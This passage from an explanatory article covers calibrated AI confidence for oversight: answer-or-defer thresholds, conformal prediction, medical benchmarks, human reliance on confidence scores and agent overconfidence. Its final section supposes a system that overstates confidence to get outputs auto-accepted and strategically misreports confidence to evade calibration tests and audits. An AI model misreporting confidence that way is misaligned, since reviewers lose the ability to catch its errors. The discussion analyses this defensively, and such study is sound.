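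Exact arithmetic doesn't correct a bad likelihood, and the errors multiply across answers. Suppose each answer favours one product over another by 3 to 1, but the language model estimates 9 to 1. After three independent answers, the correct odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. The assistant calculates 729 to 1, or 0.9986. It ranks the right product first, but its estimated chance of being wrong is about 26 times too low.

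SMC tolerates random errors in a likelihood if they average out, but asking the language model repeatedly can't remove an error that the model makes consistently. A similar problem arises when a language model writes the program that checks the text, as in some experiments by McCurdy and colleagues, where a large model wrote the programs that test for a grammatical construction. If a program tests for the construction incorrectly, SMC still produces text that passes the test.

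Temperature scaling can correct a language model's likelihoods as well as its confidence. In the shopping example, a temperature of 2 would restore the correct ratios. VPP performs the same kind of operation when it flattens its weights early in a run, but it follows a fixed schedule that ends with no flattening. Choosing the right amount of flattening would require past cases with a known true hypothesis.

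## Using confidence in oversight and deployment

Someone who knows how likely an answer is to be correct still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose a correct answer gains b, a wrong one costs c and abstaining is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being correct is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero exactly when

p > c / (b + c).

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9. For tests, Kalai and colleagues propose using the same rule in reverse, choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty for errors from it. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of stated confidence on brain MRI questions, credits Chow's "reject option" with formalising this trade-off between errors and abstentions.

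Following the rule does harm when the model is overconfident. If only 75% of the answers given at 0.9 are correct, acting on one yields 0.75b − 0.25 × 9b = −1.5b on average, and the user would do better to ignore the model. In the 100-answer example, recalibrating 0.9 to 0.75 prevents the loss, but then no answer passes the threshold. The user can find answers worth acting on only if the model's confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

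Miscalibration matters here only if it moves an answer across the threshold. A model that gives 0.5 to answers that are right 70% of the time does this user no harm, because 0.7 is also too low to act on. Calibration errors near the top of the scale do the most harm, and confidence measures seem to differ most there. *Answer or Defer?* cites a comparison of nine measures on medical image questions, in which they differed most at high confidence, where a clinician would act. It also cites audits in which models' average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

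Abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0, because a reviewer usually takes over the case. If the reviewer is right with probability r and their time costs k, the model should answer when p > r − k/(b + c). With the same b and c as before and k = 0.5b, the threshold is 0.90 if the reviewer is right 95% of the time and 0.75 if they are right 80% of the time. Here r is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the model passes on, which may be harder than average.

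A confidence threshold can also be too low to test whether a model knows when to abstain. The MIR, Spain's entrance examination for medical residents, deducts a third of the points given for a correct answer when an answer is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 0.25. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) points out that a model whose least confident answers are right a third of the time never gains by abstaining, however good its confidence estimates are. In a clinic, where a wrong recommendation can do far more harm than a deferral, the threshold approaches 1. Performance then depends heavily on how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above errors, which the study measured at an AUROC of about 0.80.

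### Thresholds with a stated error rate

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labeled examples to set a threshold, guarantees an error rate even if the confidences are badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past cases with known diagnoses and wants a model to give a wrong automatic answer in at most 2% of new cases. The hospital ranks the model's wrong answers on the past cases from most to least confident and uses the confidence of the 20th as the threshold. The model answers a new case only when its confidence is higher than the threshold.

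This works because a new case from the same source as the 999 past cases is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked together. The ranking is by the model's confidence in a wrong answer, with all the correct answers at the bottom. The model can answer the new case wrongly above the threshold only if that case is in the top 20, which has a probability of at most 20/1,000. In general, with n marked cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the model's confidence in its kth most confident wrong answer, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

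This argument holds even if the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the threshold will be so high that the model answers very few cases. Poor discrimination therefore reduces the number of cases the model answers for the hospital instead of causing more errors.

Another version returns a set of possible answers. With 99 marked cases, the software finds the tenth-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct diagnosis. For each new patient, it then lists every diagnosis with at least that probability. By the same ranking argument, the list contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The hospital might act on lists with a single diagnosis and send longer ones to a doctor.

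Both guarantees cover all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the model handles alone. Suppose 80 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis and the lists for the other 20 always include the right one. All ten permitted errors can then fall among the 80, which would make 12.5% of the single diagnoses wrong. Likewise, if the model in the first version answers only half the cases, up to 4% of its answers can be wrong.

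The main assumption is that new cases resemble the marked ones. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to admit sicker patients, a new case is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and the guarantee lapses without any change in the threshold to show it. Like calibration, the guarantee can also hold overall but fail for a subgroup. Setting a separate threshold for each subgroup solves this if each has enough marked errors.

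### Deferring in medicine

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models recognise cases they should leave to a doctor. The first version measured only accuracy, on 50 difficult cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists.

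RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from 2026, has 200 cases. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores 0. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, and a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number. The lab has announced a paper, but the results so far come from The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On the main index, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, but it scored no more than 758, so much of its shortfall must come from its confidence ratings. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over. The open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer almost everything and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

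The scoring is lenient, though. If a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold is 0.5. A model that is 60% sure would then score best by claiming the highest confidence, which makes the index an improper score. The index penalises models that are confident when they are more likely wrong than right. If an error lost nine times as many points as a correct answer gained, the ranking could be quite different.

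*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a clinical agent that works up each patient once, gives a diagnosis and states the probability that the diagnosis is correct. The agent keeps diagnoses whose stated probability meets a threshold and defers the rest. When it kept about half the cases, its selection was as reliable as that of a method that repeats the work-up five times and checks for agreement. At list prices, the five runs cost $103 to $399 for 546 admissions, depending on the language model, compared with $1.31 for the single work-up.

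In 4 of the 546 admissions, the agent kept a wrong diagnosis at a confidence of 0.70 or more. All four involved the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts, and in each, a single imaging report had raised the agent's confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent had not ordered the pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the agent kept its wrong diagnosis but its confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a doctor. Four errors are too few to generalise from, but a reviewer could look for the cause they share, a large rise in confidence after a single imaging report.

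Training can improve the confidence scores used to decide which cases to flag. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in each report it writes. In a test of how well the calibration generalises, the trained model's expected calibration error was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the original model, and its reports were about as good. Confidence in individual sentences was harder to calibrate.

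A drop in errors does not by itself show that such training worked, because a model can make fewer errors by answering less often. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a model trained to state its uncertainty made fewer wrong recommendations per 100 patients because it abstained below a confidence threshold. The number of correct recommendations it gave up by abstaining matters as much. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* found a similar apparent improvement after medical training, but the model had lowered its confidence across the board without getting better at recognising its errors, and its accuracy had fallen.

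### What people do with a model's confidence

In most uses, a person reads the answer and decides how much to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 participants answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants did not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities or P(True).

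| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information that their explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at recognising the wrong ones.

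Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which people understood well. When the researchers counted only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better source, and when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

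*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to report reliability. In the experiment, 272 people judged from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups saw predictions from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and everyone learned after each case whether they had been right. The forest was right on 32 of the 40 cases, so a person who always followed it would have had an accuracy of 0.800.

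| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 |
| Prediction only | 0.790 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 0.796 |
| Prediction and its confidence | 0.825 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 0.815 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and only they beat the forest, by at most about one case in 40. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. An overall accuracy figure can't help anyone choose which predictions to overrule, because it is the same for every case.

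The researchers had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that the forest's confidence was suitably low for four of them and too high for the other four. Both groups with case-by-case figures trusted the figures whether or not they were right. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they followed it less often when the forest's confidence was low and more often when it was too high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), written for a medical audience, draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiment. It recommends showing physicians a system's accuracy on similar past cases, and describes this as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results don't fit this claim well. People who saw similar-case accuracy followed confident errors slightly less than those who saw the forest's confidence, but the difference was not significant,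 and both groups followed these errors more than people who saw neither. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would respond.

Other experiments also found that a reliability figure helps a little and that explanations often don't. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were more accurate when they saw a prediction, and slightly more accurate again when they also saw how uncertain it was. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, although their confidence had grown. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they trusted it too little and became too sure of themselves. *Human Decision-Making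 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong.

If people use good probabilities badly, it may be better to let the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with fact-checking. They measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability that it was true. When that probability was close to 0 or 1, people did worse than they would have by following it, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in the remaining cases made no detectable difference.

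That experiment used GPT-4o. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol the best policy would still send some cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The argument assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated and, in its basic form, that all errors are equally bad. It also concerns average accuracy on a task with known answers. Unless someone checks the automated cases, nobody will notice if the probabilities stop being calibrated.

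### Directing human review

The main argument for using self-estimates in oversight is that human attention is scarce. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and people can review 100. Reviewing a random selection finds 10 errors on average. Now suppose the model gives low confidence to 200 outputs, of which 70 are wrong, and high confidence to 800, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewing 100 of the low-confidence outputs finds 35 errors on average. The AUROC in this example is 0.78, similar to the figures for the models' own confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, so an imperfect signal can still more than triple the number of errors reviewers find.

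But the 30 confident errors never reach a reviewer. They may also be the worst ones to miss, since they include consistent false beliefs, which training on confidence often doesn't reveal. Moving 20 reviews to a random sample of the high-confidence outputs would find about 6 fewer errors, but it would let reviewers estimate how often confident outputs are wrong, which they need to know to judge whether the threshold is still safe. Twenty outputs are too few for a precise estimate, but reviewers can combine samples from successive batches.

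The second argument is the Center for Human-Compatible AI's reason for valuing the work of Lew and colleagues: a system that is unsure what a person wants can ask. The same kind of arithmetic shows when it should. Suppose an assistant thinks that its user wants some old files deleted, with probability p. Deleting them gains b if this is right and costs c if it is wrong, and a question costs k. Acting at once is worth pb − (1 − p)c. Asking first is worth pb − k, because the assistant then deletes the files only if the user agrees. Asking is better when

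1 − p > k / c.

If a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. An assistant that assigns a probability of 0.995 to being right about nearly everything would almost never ask. An assistant would also fail to ask if it considered only two things the user might want and was sure of one, when the user wanted a third. The SMCP3 experiments did not involve human preferences, so using SMCP3 to decide when to ask is still a proposal.

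### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading files and editing code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict success on programming tasks, as Barkan and colleagues did, but they also asked about the finished work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which an agent must change several files of a real software project. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

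| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after a quarter of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate after three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate on reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on reviewing the finished work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
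| AUROC when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident about finished work. Their estimated chances of success fell during the work, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was uninformative. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures a little better than reviews of the finished work did. With 100 tasks, this difference was not significant for any one model, though all three showed the same pattern. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

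These estimates would make a poor filter. If a team accepted every solution with an estimate of at least 0.7, a standard review would let through 72% of the failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than to confirm that the solution works, cut this to 45% at about twice the cost. For Claude and Gemini, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the changes reflected real information about correctness, although these differences could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both equally. A simple correction fitted to GPT's standard estimates reduced their calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt, but no such correction would help the team choose which solutions to check.

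Asking three models instead of one didn't solve the problem, because agreement is weak evidence when the models are all biased towards predicting success. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

A developer would normally run the tests before accepting a change, but the reviewers could not run code. The results are therefore evidence about judgement from reading alone.

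Long tasks also magnify small errors in confidence. If an agent must get 100 independent steps right and has a 0.99 chance on each, it completes the task 37% of the time. If its true chance per step is 0.98, it succeeds 13% of the time. An overestimate of one percentage point per step, which few calibration tests would detect, therefore makes the estimate for the whole task nearly three times too high. To succeed 90% of the time, the agent would need a chance of about 0.999 per step. Assuming independent steps is pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. Even so, an overseer who approves steps one at a time, with high confidence in each, learns little about whether the whole task will succeed. The confidence estimate should be for the whole task, as it was in these experiments.

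### When the report affects the outcome

When people use a confidence threshold to choose which outputs to check, the model's confidence affects what happens to its work, and training can then reward the model for exaggerating that confidence.

Suppose developers give a system 1 point for each accepted output and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence, as in RLCR. Outputs with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 are accepted automatically, and a reviewer checks the rest and accepts only the correct ones. If an output has a 60% chance of being correct, the system earns an average of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 by honestly stating 0.6, and 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 by stating 0.9. The Brier score is still proper, but the total reward is not, because the stated confidence also affects whether the output is accepted. Rewarding correctness instead of acceptance removes the incentive to overstate confidence,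 but someone then has to check a sample of the automatically accepted outputs too.

Training can produce this exaggeration without any deliberate deception. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that preference training has a related effect. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so models that learn from their choices may produce explanations that are more convincing than the answers deserve. Their other hypothesis is that a model that has committed to an answer simply continues with text that supports it.

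A system that strategically misreported its confidence would be harder to catch. If it could recognise which outputs people would object to, it could state high confidence on those and honest confidence on everything else. Ordinary calibration tests would be unlikely to detect this, since one such output in 10,000 changes the expected calibration error by at most 0.0001. Random audits don't help much either, because a check of 200 of the 10,000 outputs has only a 2% chance of including it. For rare, high-stakes actions such as deleting data or sending money, it is therefore safer to base approval requirements on the action's possible consequences, regardless of the system's confidence.
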